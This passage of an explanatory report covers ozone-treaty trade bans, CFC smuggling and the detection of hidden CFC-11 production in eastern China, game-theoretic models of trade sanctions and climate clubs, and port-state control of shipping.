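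The Kigali Amendment also bans trade in HFCs with non-parties. It took effect in 2019, but the trade bans do not start until 1 January 2033, so a country can stay outside the HFC limits for 14 years before Article 4 restricts its trade in the chemicals. Under the original treaty, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties one year after it took effect.

The bans on HFC trade will also be narrower. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* currently has no clause on products that contain HFCs or on goods made with them, and its definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside a manufactured product. A country that rejects the limits could therefore keep selling air conditioners filled with HFCs to members, unless those members restrict such products under their own laws. Exports of this kind seem to have worried Korea in 1992. The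 promise to discourage exports of technology and the exemption for non-parties that meet the limits do both extend to HFCs.

More than 160 of the treaty's 198 members, including China, India and the United States, have ratified the amendment. That leaves fewer than 40, which would count as non-parties for HFCs if they have not ratified by 2033. Governments that ratified early may have wanted to avoid the coming ban, but they cannot have been responding to lost trade in HFCs, because none has been lost. The Fund also helps developing countries cut HFCs, so the same two explanations overlap again. Any states still outside when the ban begins could provide a better test of it, though a weak one if they mainly want to sell finished air conditioners.

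## Smuggling and hidden production under the ozone treaty

Once nearly every country had joined the Montreal Protocol, chemical companies had almost nowhere outside it to move production. But CFC production could still grow in member countries. Developing countries could legally expand it until their later deadlines took effect, and smugglers and secret producers broke the rules for profit.

### Growth that the treaty allowed

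Developing countries did not have to start limiting CFCs until 1999, three years after the American ban on production. Down To Earth's *Drop in consumption level of CFCs, halons* reports that between 1986 and 1990, CFC consumption fell by about 335,000 tonnes in industrialised countries and rose by about 7,400 tonnes in developing ones. The rise was only about 2% of the fall, but the figures leave out China and India, which had not yet reported. The OECD's later figure of about 7% includes China.

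Production followed a similar course. In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) report that developing countries' production of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, peaked in the late 1990s at just under 50,000 tonnes a year. Global CFC-11 emissions had reached about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so the new production was small compared with what rich countries had given up.

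The treaty gave developing countries a reason to expand before their limits began. According to UNEP, each country's limits were based on its average production and consumption from 1995 to 1997. In 2007 a country could still consume 15% of its average consumption. A country that had raised its consumption from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes by the mid-1990s could therefore use 3,000 tonnes in 2007 instead of 1,500.

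This growth, whatever its cause, kept CFCs cheap in some countries after others had banned them. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based campaign group, argues that this guaranteed smugglers a plentiful supply.

### Why smuggling paid

Let g be the gap between the price of a tonne in the restricted market and its price at the source. Let t be the cost of transporting and disguising it, p the chance that customs officers catch the smuggler, and L the loss if they do. Smuggling pays if

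g > t + p × L

A phase-out raises g, because legal supplies shrink while people still own equipment that needs the chemical. In the 1990s, most owners of air-conditioning and refrigeration plants had not converted their plants to substitutes.

In the United States, Congress widened the gap further with a tax meant to speed up the switch to substitutes. The tax applied to new and imported CFCs from 1990, starting at $1.37 a pound and reaching $5.35 by 1995. A 30-pound tank then sold legally for about $250, of which about $160 was tax. A smuggler who charged the same price could keep the tax that an honest importer paid.

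### Routes and disguises

The first major case came to light in Florida in the mid-1990s, when American investigators launched Operation Cool Breeze. Most of the illegal CFCs came from Russia through European brokers and were usually declared as cargo in transit to another country. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, one Florida prosecutor said that CFCs were second only to cocaine in value among contraband entering Miami. Other supplies reportedly came from India and China, or from factories in rich countries that could still legally produce CFCs for the developing world.

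Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled, because trade in recycled material remained legal. Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy* describes cylinders of newly made CFC-12, a refrigerant, entering the United States this way. Recycled CFCs are chemically identical to new ones, so inspectors had trouble telling them apart, much as they had trouble identifying circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Other smugglers passed CFCs off as HCFCs, the less damaging substitutes, or hid illegal cylinders behind a layer of legal ones.

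*A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, published by the European industry body EFCTC, gives an estimate of up to 38,000 tons of illegal trade a year in the mid-1990s, equal to 20% of legal trade. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* cites a later estimate of 20,000 tons a year, about 20% of world production. By then the trade had shifted towards South Asia and other developing regions, where limits had begun in 1999. Nobody could count these shipments directly, and legal producers had an interest in stressing the problem. Still, the estimates suggest that the black market shrank at roughly the same rate as the legal one.

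### What licensing added

In 1997 the members agreed that each must license imports and exports of the chemicals, including used and recycled ones. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Risk Assessment of Illegal Trade in HCFCs* calls this response "somewhat belated", since smuggling had soared years before.

Licensing works best when the importing and exporting governments compare their records. In 2010 Russian officials in St Petersburg seized 39 tonnes of supposedly recycled CFCs from China. The importer had tried three times to get a licence, and the Chinese authorities confirmed that they had issued no licences to export recycled CFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency links both parties to the contract, a Russian buyer and a broker in Britain, to the illegal trade of the 1990s. But more than 600 tonnes of recycled CFCs had already gone from China to Russia in 2007 and 2008.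 In the condition for smuggling, licences raise p only if somebody checks them.

### Smuggled HFCs in Europe

The same pattern appeared when the European Union began cutting its supply of HFCs in 2015, four years before the Kigali Amendment required any country to do so. Factories elsewhere could still legally make the gases, and reports of HFCs sold in Europe outside the official quotas began in 2016. As the Union approached a 37% cut in supply in 2018, prices rose to between six and 13 times their 2015 level, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Increases that large made smuggling profitable enough to justify its costs and risks.

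The European limit is a product rule, but it affects foreign producers only if their gas passes through the official system. Smuggled cylinders add emissions that the quota was meant to prevent and undercut importers who obey the rule.

### The slowdown in the decline of CFC-11

Border controls cannot catch a company that makes a banned chemical and sells it inside the same country. Dialogue Earth reports that China announced it had stopped making and importing CFCs in July 2007, two and a half years early. By then, reported world production of CFC-11 was close to zero. About 1.4 million tonnes remained in old products, mostly foam, and would leak out slowly. Scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster as this store ran down.

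It fell more slowly instead. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found a steady decline of about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, and only about half that rate by 2015 to 2017. They worked out emissions from the difference between what the atmosphere destroyed and what it lost overall:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air

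If sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys 95,000 of the 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the air in a year, but the total falls by only 28,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 67,000. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 tonnes a year in the previous decade. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

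That calculation assumes that air circulates much the same way every year. More detailed simulations showed that unusual winds had caused some of the slowdown, and that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half the estimate. But winds could not explain all of the slowdown, because CFC-11 was also building up in the Northern Hemisphere relative to the Southern, and the simulations reproduced this only when emissions rose. After 2012, autumn air samples rich in CFC-11 at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii also began to contain more of other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

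Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. The most plausible innocent explanation was that old foam had started to leak faster, perhaps as people demolished buildings, but the fraction escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions had fallen.

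### How scientists traced the gas to eastern China

By the time air reaches Hawaii, winds have mixed pollution from many places. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues looked for the source using two stations much closer to the suspected region: Gosan, on a South Korean island about 500 kilometres north-east of Shanghai, and Hateruma, in southern Japan. When a plume of polluted air passes over a station, the concentration of CFC-11 briefly jumps above its background level.

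A weather model can show where that air has been and how much a given emission in each region would add to the reading. Suppose that there are only two regions, A and B. For every 1,000 tonnes a year that A emits, the model predicts an extra 2 parts per trillion on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. The same emissions from B would add nothing on Monday and 3 parts per trillion on Tuesday. If the station records 10 parts per trillion above background on Monday and 11 on Tuesday, then

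2A = 10 and A + 3B = 11

so A emits 5,000 tonnes a year and B emits 2,000. Real studies use years of readings and many regions, and the weather models contain errors, so they find a range of emissions that fits the data reasonably well.

In 2019, Rigby's team reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of the banned chemical in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reported that this was about 40% to 60% of the global rise. Stations outside Asia showed no matching increase, but the network covered only part of the world and could not locate the rest of the new emissions.

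In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, mainly in the area that the air measurements later identified.

### The crackdown and the fall in emissions

According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. It had already announced a crackdown in August 2018. Inspections in late 2018 and 2019 uncovered little production compared with the rise in emissions.

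Montzka and colleagues estimate that global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. The fall came before the pandemic closed factories in 2020. Readings at Gosan and Hateruma indicate that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 below its average for 2014 to 2017. That reduction accounts for roughly 60% (±30 percentage points) of the global fall.

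Enforcement is the most likely cause of the decline, but it may not have been simply a response to the published research. Eastern Chinese emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which is used to make CFC-11, fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. Production may therefore have started to decline in 2017 or early 2018, before the first paper came out in May 2018. Publication could still have maintained pressure on producers and discouraged them from starting again.

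Total hidden production remains very uncertain because much of the gas is still inside new foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. It probably added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's store of CFC-11, which will leak for decades. But if production has stayed low, the extra chlorine should be less than 2.5% of the total from other gases.

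### Trade agreements as extra enforcement

The ozone treaty has mild penalties. Members can offer a country help, caution it or suspend its treaty rights, and suspension could expose it to the trade ban in Article 4. As of 2022 they had never suspended a country's rights, according to Lundberg and colleagues. The CFC-11 case was the first known substantive violation, in the words of CIRES, an American research institute whose scientists helped uncover it.

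A regional trade agreement can add a stronger threat, since a partner that breaks an ozone commitment may face tariffs on unrelated goods. Lundberg and colleagues compared countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals in the three years before and after they signed such agreements. Forty-four of the agreements in force had clauses requiring members to control these chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. Signing an agreement without such a clause was associated with an average rise in CFC consumption of about 980 tonnes (weighted by damage to ozone) relative to the treaty's limits, though most countries were well below their limits and stayed below them. When the agreement had a clause, consumption instead fell slightly further below the limit.

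Clauses that a partner could enforce through a formal dispute worked no better than the others. Lundberg and colleagues suggest this is because few countries were breaking the limits, so the threat of a dispute was seldom relevant. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether trade penalties would stop a determined cheat. The consumption data also come from governments' own reports, so a study based on them could not have found the missing CFC-11.

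Trade agreements did not stop firms from replacing HCFCs with HFCs, which have problems of their own. When a country's HCFC limit fell by 1%, its HFC emissions rose by about 0.2%. The increase was larger after the country signed a trade agreement, whether or not the agreement had an ozone clause.

### Why this cheating was detectable

CFC-11 has no significant natural source and stays in the air for about 50 years. A hidden factory therefore adds to a worldwide total that scientists can measure from a mountain in Hawaii. They did not need access to Chinese factories or the government's permission, because the stations that located the source were in South Korea and Japan. (Training an AI model releases no comparable chemical, and detecting it or smuggled chips requires other methods.)

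Even for gases, illegal production is much harder to detect when some production is legal. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, and according to UNEP, members reported making almost 596,000 tonnes of otherwise phased-out substances in 2024. Air measurements show how much gas escaped, but not whether its producer broke the law. Smaller changes in emissions can also fall within the margin of error. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* found that emissions of another foam-making gas rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020, but eastern China could have accounted for all of that rise or none of it. Newer stations inside China can now detect emissions from provinces that Gosan barely covers, but they depend on China's cooperation.

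The slowness of the harm mattered as much as the quality of the measurements. Emissions started to rise around 2013, the first paper appeared in 2018, and emissions returned to their earlier level in 2019. Ozone loss depends on chlorine that builds up over decades, so stopping after six years still prevented most of the damage from continued production. When a single failure anywhere can cause the harm, as with the release of a dangerous pathogen, detection after five years could come far too late.

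## When a threat to cut trade makes countries join

A government can enjoy the benefits of a treaty without joining it. The ozone layer protects people everywhere, including those whose governments leave the cost of preserving it to others, so each government has a reason to stay out even if all would be better off if everyone joined. Economists call this free riding. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's can remove the reason to stay out, and Scott Barrett has studied when it does so since publishing a paper on the question in 1997.

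The economist William Nordhaus (2015) quantified the temptation in *Climate Clubs*. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, about $4 of that falls on the United States. An American government that counted only American losses would therefore pay at most $4 to prevent a tonne of emissions.

Promises alone have not overcome this. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in world carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet that target individually, and none did. World emissions had risen 32% by 2004. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to change what is in their interest. In his view, most environmental treaties fail to do this.

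### Ten countries and a trade ban

Suppose ten identical countries are deciding whether to join a treaty. Joining costs a country 5. Each member's effort gives every country a benefit of 1, whether or not it has joined, and each trading partner is also worth 1. Let k be the number of other countries that have joined.

If the treaty leaves trade alone, every country has nine trading partners, and

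joining pays (k + 1) − 5 + 9 = k + 5

staying out pays k + 9

A country is always better off by 4 if it stays out, because it avoids the cost of 5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own effort. So no country joins and each gets 9, although each would get 14 if all ten joined.

Now suppose that members trade only with members, which leaves outsiders to trade with one another. Then

joining pays (k + 1) − 5 + k = 2k − 4

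staying out pays k + (9 − k) = 9

| Others inside (k) | Joining, open trade | Staying out, open trade | Joining, with ban | Staying out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −4 | 9 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

Under the ban, an outsider gets 9 however many countries join, because each new member gives it a benefit of 1 but takes away a trading partner worth 1. A member gains 2 from each newcomer, 1 from the newcomer's effort and 1 from trade with it. Joining therefore leaves a country worse off if six others are members, but better off if seven are.

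### Getting past the tipping point

The ban creates two stable outcomes. If nobody has joined, a country that joins alone loses all its trade and gets a payoff of −4, so nobody joins. If all ten have joined, a country that leaves reduces its payoff from 14 to 9, so nobody leaves. Anything in between is unstable. With eight members, for example, each of the two outsiders could raise its payoff from 9 to 12 by joining. The tipping point is the number of members at which joining becomes the better choice. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the ozone treaty as having had a tipping point.

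However, the ban gives the first countries no reason to join. A government that gave each of the other nine a 50% chance of joining would expect 4.5 of them to join on average. Its average payoff would then be 5 if it joined and 9 if it stayed out. A cautious government would wait, and if all ten are cautious, the treaty never starts.

A minimum-participation clause can solve this problem. Suppose the treaty, including its trade ban, takes effect only once eight countries have ratified it. If fewer than eight ratify, nothing changes and every country gets 9. If eight or more ratify, each member gets at least 10. Ratifying can no longer leave a country worse off than staying out. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986.

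The clause is much weaker without a trade ban. Suppose the treaty needs eight members but leaves trade open, and one of the eight leaves. Under the clause, the treaty should lapse, which would punish the deserter along with everyone else. But the remaining seven would get 11 each by carrying on and only 9 by letting the treaty lapse, so they have good reason to rewrite the clause. If they do, the deserter gets 16, compared with 12 as a member. With a trade ban, it gets 9 whether the others carry on or not. The Kyoto Protocol also needed a minimum number of ratifications to take effect but had no trade ban, and Barrett concludes that this requirement did little to change what countries did.

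Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, used a laboratory experiment to test the value of starting together. Groups of players voted on whether to make trade conditional on contributing to a shared benefit. In one version, a single vote imposed the condition on everyone. In the other, the condition applied only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Players tried to impose the condition more often in the first version, but they coordinated more successfully in the second and did better overall. Laboratory players are a poor stand-in for governments, which can talk for years before deciding, but the result suggests that a trade threat works better when a large group adopts it jointly.

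### Why members would carry out the threat

The example assumes that members will stop trading with outsiders, but they may not want to. Suppose that nine countries have joined and the tenth announces that it never will. Each member loses trade worth 1 under the ban, so all nine would be better off lifting it. If the tenth country expects them to do that, the threat won't deter it from staying out, because it can keep its trade and get 18.

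Severe threats are especially hard to believe. Barrett pointed out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that the more a country gains by free riding, the harsher the punishment has to be, and that harsher punishments usually hurt the punishers more too.

He argues that the ozone treaty succeeded because leakage made the trade ban worth imposing. Suppose each member loses 1.5 in industry and protection through leakage as long as members trade with an outsider. If each member loses only 1 from a ban that prevents this leakage, the members want to keep the ban even if the outsider never joins. The same leakage that discourages a country from acting alone therefore gives a group of countries a reason to ban trade with outsiders.

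For the ban to hold, though, the losses from breaking it have to fall on the member that breaks it. A member that quietly resumes trade with the outsider keeps the whole gain of 1, while every country shares the extra damage to the ozone layer. Unless its own industry suffers too, that member may be tempted to break the ban and rely on the others to maintain it. Companies that have already paid to comply help to maintain the ban, because they will press their government to keep out cheaper rivals.

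A threat that works is seldom carried out, so few cases exist to test the theory. In one, Russia, already a member of the ozone treaty, warned that it would miss its limits. According to Barrett, the other members threatened, more by implication than openly, to restrict its trade, and the threat worked. He argues that a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can also deter members from cheating, because a member cannot gain more by breaking some rules than by abandoning them all.

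Trade agreements are easier to enforce than climate agreements. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, the state that had decided the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start. Barrett explains that trade takes place between pairs of countries, so an injured country can withdraw a benefit from the offender alone. Climate agreements lack this remedy because a stable climate benefits every country, including those that do nothing to protect it.

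### Doubts about a climate ban

Barrett does not think that the ozone treaty's trade ban can simply be copied for climate change. Only a few industries used CFCs, but almost every product causes some greenhouse-gas emissions. A ban broad enough to cover those products would cut off a large share of world trade and hurt the countries imposing it. A measure limited to the emissions from making each product would raise the same problem of proof that defeated the ban on goods made with CFCs.

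Barrett also doubts that other countries would accept such a ban as legitimate, because it is unclear who should decide what each country owes or how severe the penalty should be. A target that thinks the treaty unfair may respond with a trade war. He would punish only free riders, meaning countries that want the benefit but leave others to pay for it. A poor country that gains little from the treaty isn't a free rider. He argues that the ozone treaty's payments to developing countries helped make its trade threat fair.

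The penalties under the Kyoto Protocol avoided a trade war but were too weak to deter anyone. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel the penalty. Other members could bar it from trading emission permits, but shutting out a large seller would raise the price for every buyer. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target, which its government had given up on meeting.

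Barrett instead proposes a separate agreement for each heavily traded industry. Aluminium was his leading candidate in 2008, when 12 countries made 82% of the world's supply using only two smelting technologies. Members would refuse to import aluminium from non-members, and poorer countries would get help with the cost of complying. He expects this threat to be more credible than a general trade ban because these industries are the most exposed to leakage. But these agreements would leave out electricity, which causes far more emissions and is rarely traded across borders.

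### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a simpler threat. Members of his climate club would keep a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on a product's carbon content, because its purpose is to make countries join. A border charge based on carbon would put little pressure on the United States to clean up its coal-fired power stations, for example, because the country exports less than 1% of its electricity.

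His example for the United States assumes a carbon price of $25 a tonne and a club that already contains the other rich countries. All figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | US joins, no tariff | US stays out, no tariff | US joins, 4% tariff | US stays out, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided in the US | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
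| Effect of the club's tariffs | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With it, the country is $44.1 billion better off inside.

Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion the United States gains by taxing imports from countries still outside the club. When a large economy puts a small tariff on imports, foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep their customers, and so bear part of the tax. Nordhaus therefore answers the problem of credibility differently. Members would profit directly from the penalty, so it would be worth imposing even without leakage.

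Nordhaus then simulated the club with the world divided into 15 regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. These are some of the results:

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | about 3 |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | about 4 |

(The approximate figures are averages for clubs whose membership kept changing in the simulation.)

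The club fails at $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the carbon price. In the model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so quadrupling the carbon price makes the cuts about 16 times as expensive. The penalty for staying out does not rise with the carbon price, and it shrinks as countries leave because fewer members remain to charge the tariff.

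Regions that emit a lot of carbon for each dollar of output joined least often. Across all combinations with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%.

The simulation makes it too easy for a club to get started. It begins with some group of members, picks several regions at random and lets them all switch sides together if each would gain. In the ten-country example, it would eventually pick eight or more outsiders at once and move them in together, which separate governments find hard to do. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly object that Nordhaus's results don't show whether countries would join regardless of what others did or only if enough others joined.

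### When outsiders hit back

If club members profit from taxing outsiders' goods, outsiders can also profit from taxing members' goods. Nordhaus assumes that countries first amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate would not be credible, because countries refrain from putting tariffs on each other only when they expect the same in return.

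In the American example, retaliation could wipe out the $36.7 billion gain from joining. If the United States lost nothing more, it would still do better to join, because staying out would save it $8.2 billion but bring a $15.6 billion penalty. But retaliatory tariffs could also hurt American exporters after it joined, which would shrink or eliminate the advantage of joining.

Barrett and Dannenberg compared the possible outcomes with and without retaliation. If outsiders cannot retaliate, the tariff may produce a full club, a partial one or none. A partial club forms when early members gain from taxing many outsiders, but the last few countries would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions. If outsiders can retaliate, either nobody joins or the choice resembles the ten-country example, in which the ban also hurts both sides and a country joins only if enough others do. Retaliation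 makes it more likely that nobody joins. Even when a full club is possible, staying out is the safer choice for a country unsure whether others will join. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), again concludes that countries acting separately cannot rely on reaching the better outcome.

Differences between countries add to the difficulty. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries with different demands for fuel and different losses from climate change. They found that a threatened embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the groups differed. In some cases the agreement's members would not have wanted to carry out the threat, though payments between countries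 could make it credible again.

Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example, not a proposal ready for adoption, and warns that it could endanger an open trading system that took decades to build. His figures are most useful for comparing clubs. They are a poor guide to what a real tariff would achieve because they leave out retaliation, the most likely response from a large trading country.

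### When the threat fails

The ten-country example can be extended to show what a trade threat depends on. Let N be the number of countries, v the value of each trading partner, and F the amount a country saves by free riding, which is the cost of joining minus the benefit to itself of its own effort. Joining pays once the number of other members exceeds

T = (N − 1)/2 + F/(2v)

In the example, F is 4 and v is 1, so T is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5. If T is N − 1 or more, the threat fails, because a country doesn't gain by joining even when every other country has joined.

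Low gains from trade raise T. If each trading partner is worth 0.4 instead of 1, T is 9.5, but there are only nine other countries. A country that stayed out after all the others had joined would get 9, compared with 8.6 for joining. Every country would get only 3.6 if nobody joined, so the treaty would still be worth having, but a trade ban could not keep countries in it. This is one reason a ban limited to a single product may not be enough. It is also why the ozone ban put much less pressure on India than on Thailand.

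T also rises with the cost of compliance. If joining costs 8 instead of 5, T is 8, so a country gains from joining only if all nine others do, and a single holdout keeps the rest from gaining. Nordhaus's club has the same problem when the carbon price reaches $100.

A large economy that stays outside can make the threat fail even if every other country is willing to join. Suppose trade with one of the ten is worth 5 to each of the others, and this country refuses to join. Another country gets 13 by staying out and trading with it, but at most 12 by joining, even if all eight remaining countries are inside. If the large economy joins first, a country gains from joining once four of the smaller ones are also in, so the tipping point falls from seven other members to five.

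After the United States, the largest economy in the Kyoto Protocol, announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan worried about leakage and demanded more generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests. They got it and ratified, but Barrett notes that the concession reduced what the treaty achieved. In the talks on a successor, the United States wanted commitments from China and India, which wanted rich countries to cut emissions first, according to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*. With all three outside the agreement, the remaining countries would have cut themselves off from a large part of the world economy by banning trade with them.

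Several middle-sized countries can have the same effect as one large economy if they trade mainly with each other. Each loses little when the treaty's members refuse to trade with it. If one joined alone, the treaty's own ban would cut it off from its most important partners, so the bloc doesn't need to forbid its members to join. The treaty's members would have to offer a country enough new trade to make up for that loss, or persuade most of the bloc to join at the same time.

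## Refusing entry to foreign ships, airlines and goods on safety grounds

A government can refuse entry to the particular ship, airline or shipment it considers unsafe without threatening a country's whole trade. Shipping is a hard test of this power, because the ships that do the damage can go anywhere and their owners can choose which country's law governs them.

### Flags of convenience

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, called its flag state, which has almost exclusive authority over the ship on the high seas. Each country sets its own conditions for registration, and many run open registers, which accept ships from foreign owners. Critics call these flags of convenience, because an owner can pick the flag with the lowest taxes, the fewest rules on crews or the laxest inspections.

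Changing a ship's flag takes paperwork and a fee. In the condition for moving a plant, c > d + t + k, the cost of a new plant (k) is close to zero because the owner keeps the same ship. Many owners register their ships abroad. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that the ten largest open registers hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, with Liberia alone holding 18.1%. To Vima, citing United Nations figures, reported that Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, of which only 562 flew the Greek flag.

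The law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but it does not let other countries ignore the flag if the link is missing. A flag state that tightens its rules therefore risks losing ships, and the fees they pay, to one that does not.

### Inspection in port

A ship has to load and unload somewhere, and a country may set conditions for entering its ports. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and lost 223,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), under which they inspect foreign ships to common standards and share the results. Acting together matters because a single strict port would lose business to its neighbours. Inspectors also apply the main safety and pollution treaties to ships registered in countries that have not joined them,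 so an owner cannot escape the treaties by registering a ship in one of those countries.

Inspectors can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, and can ban one that keeps failing inspections. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times (4.18% of inspections) and banned 19 ships, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The Paris MoU also grades flag states by how often inspectors detained their ships over three years. The method treats a detention rate of 7% as normal and allows for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are

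0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag goes on the black list if its ships have more detentions than the upper limit, on the white list if they have fewer than the lower limit, and on the grey list if they fall in between. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a lower limit of 369 and an upper limit of 433. They had 338 detentions, so Panama is on the white list. Cameroon's ships had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, against an upper limit of 15, which puts Cameroon at the bottom of the black list.

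Liberia and the Marshall Islands are on the white list too, so a flag of convenience is not necessarily a bad one. Ships from white-list flags that have undergone an international audit can qualify as low-risk and face fewer inspections, which gives a large register a commercial reason to turn away the worst ships. But the standard is fairly lenient, since 5.9% of inspections of Panamanian ships led to detention, well above the 2025 average for all flags.

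It is harder to show that inspections make shipping safer. The authorities that inspect ships in Asia and the Pacific say their work has been effective because casualties and detentions fell together, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But both would also fall if something other than inspections had improved the ships. The detention rate is also ambiguous, since it can rise because ships are getting worse or because inspectors are getting better at choosing which to board. The Paris MoU found no particular defect behind the recent increase in its region's detention rate.

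Port inspections miss ships that pass a country's coast without stopping, so a ship that calls only at ports with lax inspections may never be inspected strictly. Foreign ships have a right to pass along the coast, and the coastal state generally cannot impose its own design rules on them while they do. The Paris MoU reports that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' waters without calling at a port, and that some sail under false flags with forged certificates.

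### The American rule on double hulls

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil, according to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) ranks the spill, at about 37,000 tonnes, only 36th among tanker spills since 1967, but it fouled a coast that Americans cared about. The ship had a single hull, with one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. A double hull has a second layer, with a gap between the two, so a shallow gash may not release any oil.

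Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It required new tankers trading to the United States to have double hulls, and barred existing single-hull tankers from that trade as they reached certain ages, from 1995 to 2015. Both rules applied to foreign and American ships. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) pointed out that the law kept old tankers away from the United States but did not retire them.

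In March 1992 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, added a similar rule to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more ordered after 6 July 1993 had to have double hulls or an approved alternative, according to the IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*. Owners had to convert or retire existing tankers when they were 25 or 30 years old.

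The United States did not accept the international version of its own double-hull rule. It objected that the international version differed in which ships it covered and allowed an alternative called the mid-deck design, according to the Federal Register (1995). Marine Link's *Double Hull Update* noted that no tanker of this design was in operation or under construction. In December 1992 the American government declared that the international rules would not bind it without its express approval.

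For new tankers, then, the United States was alone for less than two years. It is hard to know how much its market would have changed the world's fleet without the treaty. A shipowner ordering a tanker in 1991 would probably not have wanted to give up American ports for the ship's whole life. But the National Research Council found no sign that customers generally paid more to use a double-hull ship, and from 1992 to 1995 tankers earned only about 60% of what a new one needed to make a 10% return. The council's *Conclusions and Recommendations* put the extra cost of replacing the world's single-hull tankers with double-hull ones, and of running them, at about $30 billion over 20 years. Owners whose tankers never used American ports would have had little commercial reason to pay their share.

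The difference between American and international rules lasted longer for old tankers and created a risk of regulatory leakage. The American age limit was typically 25 years and the international one 30, so a tanker barred from the United States could carry oil elsewhere for another five years. The European Commission warned in a proposal published by EU Monitor that from 2005 such ships might shift to other regions, including Europe.

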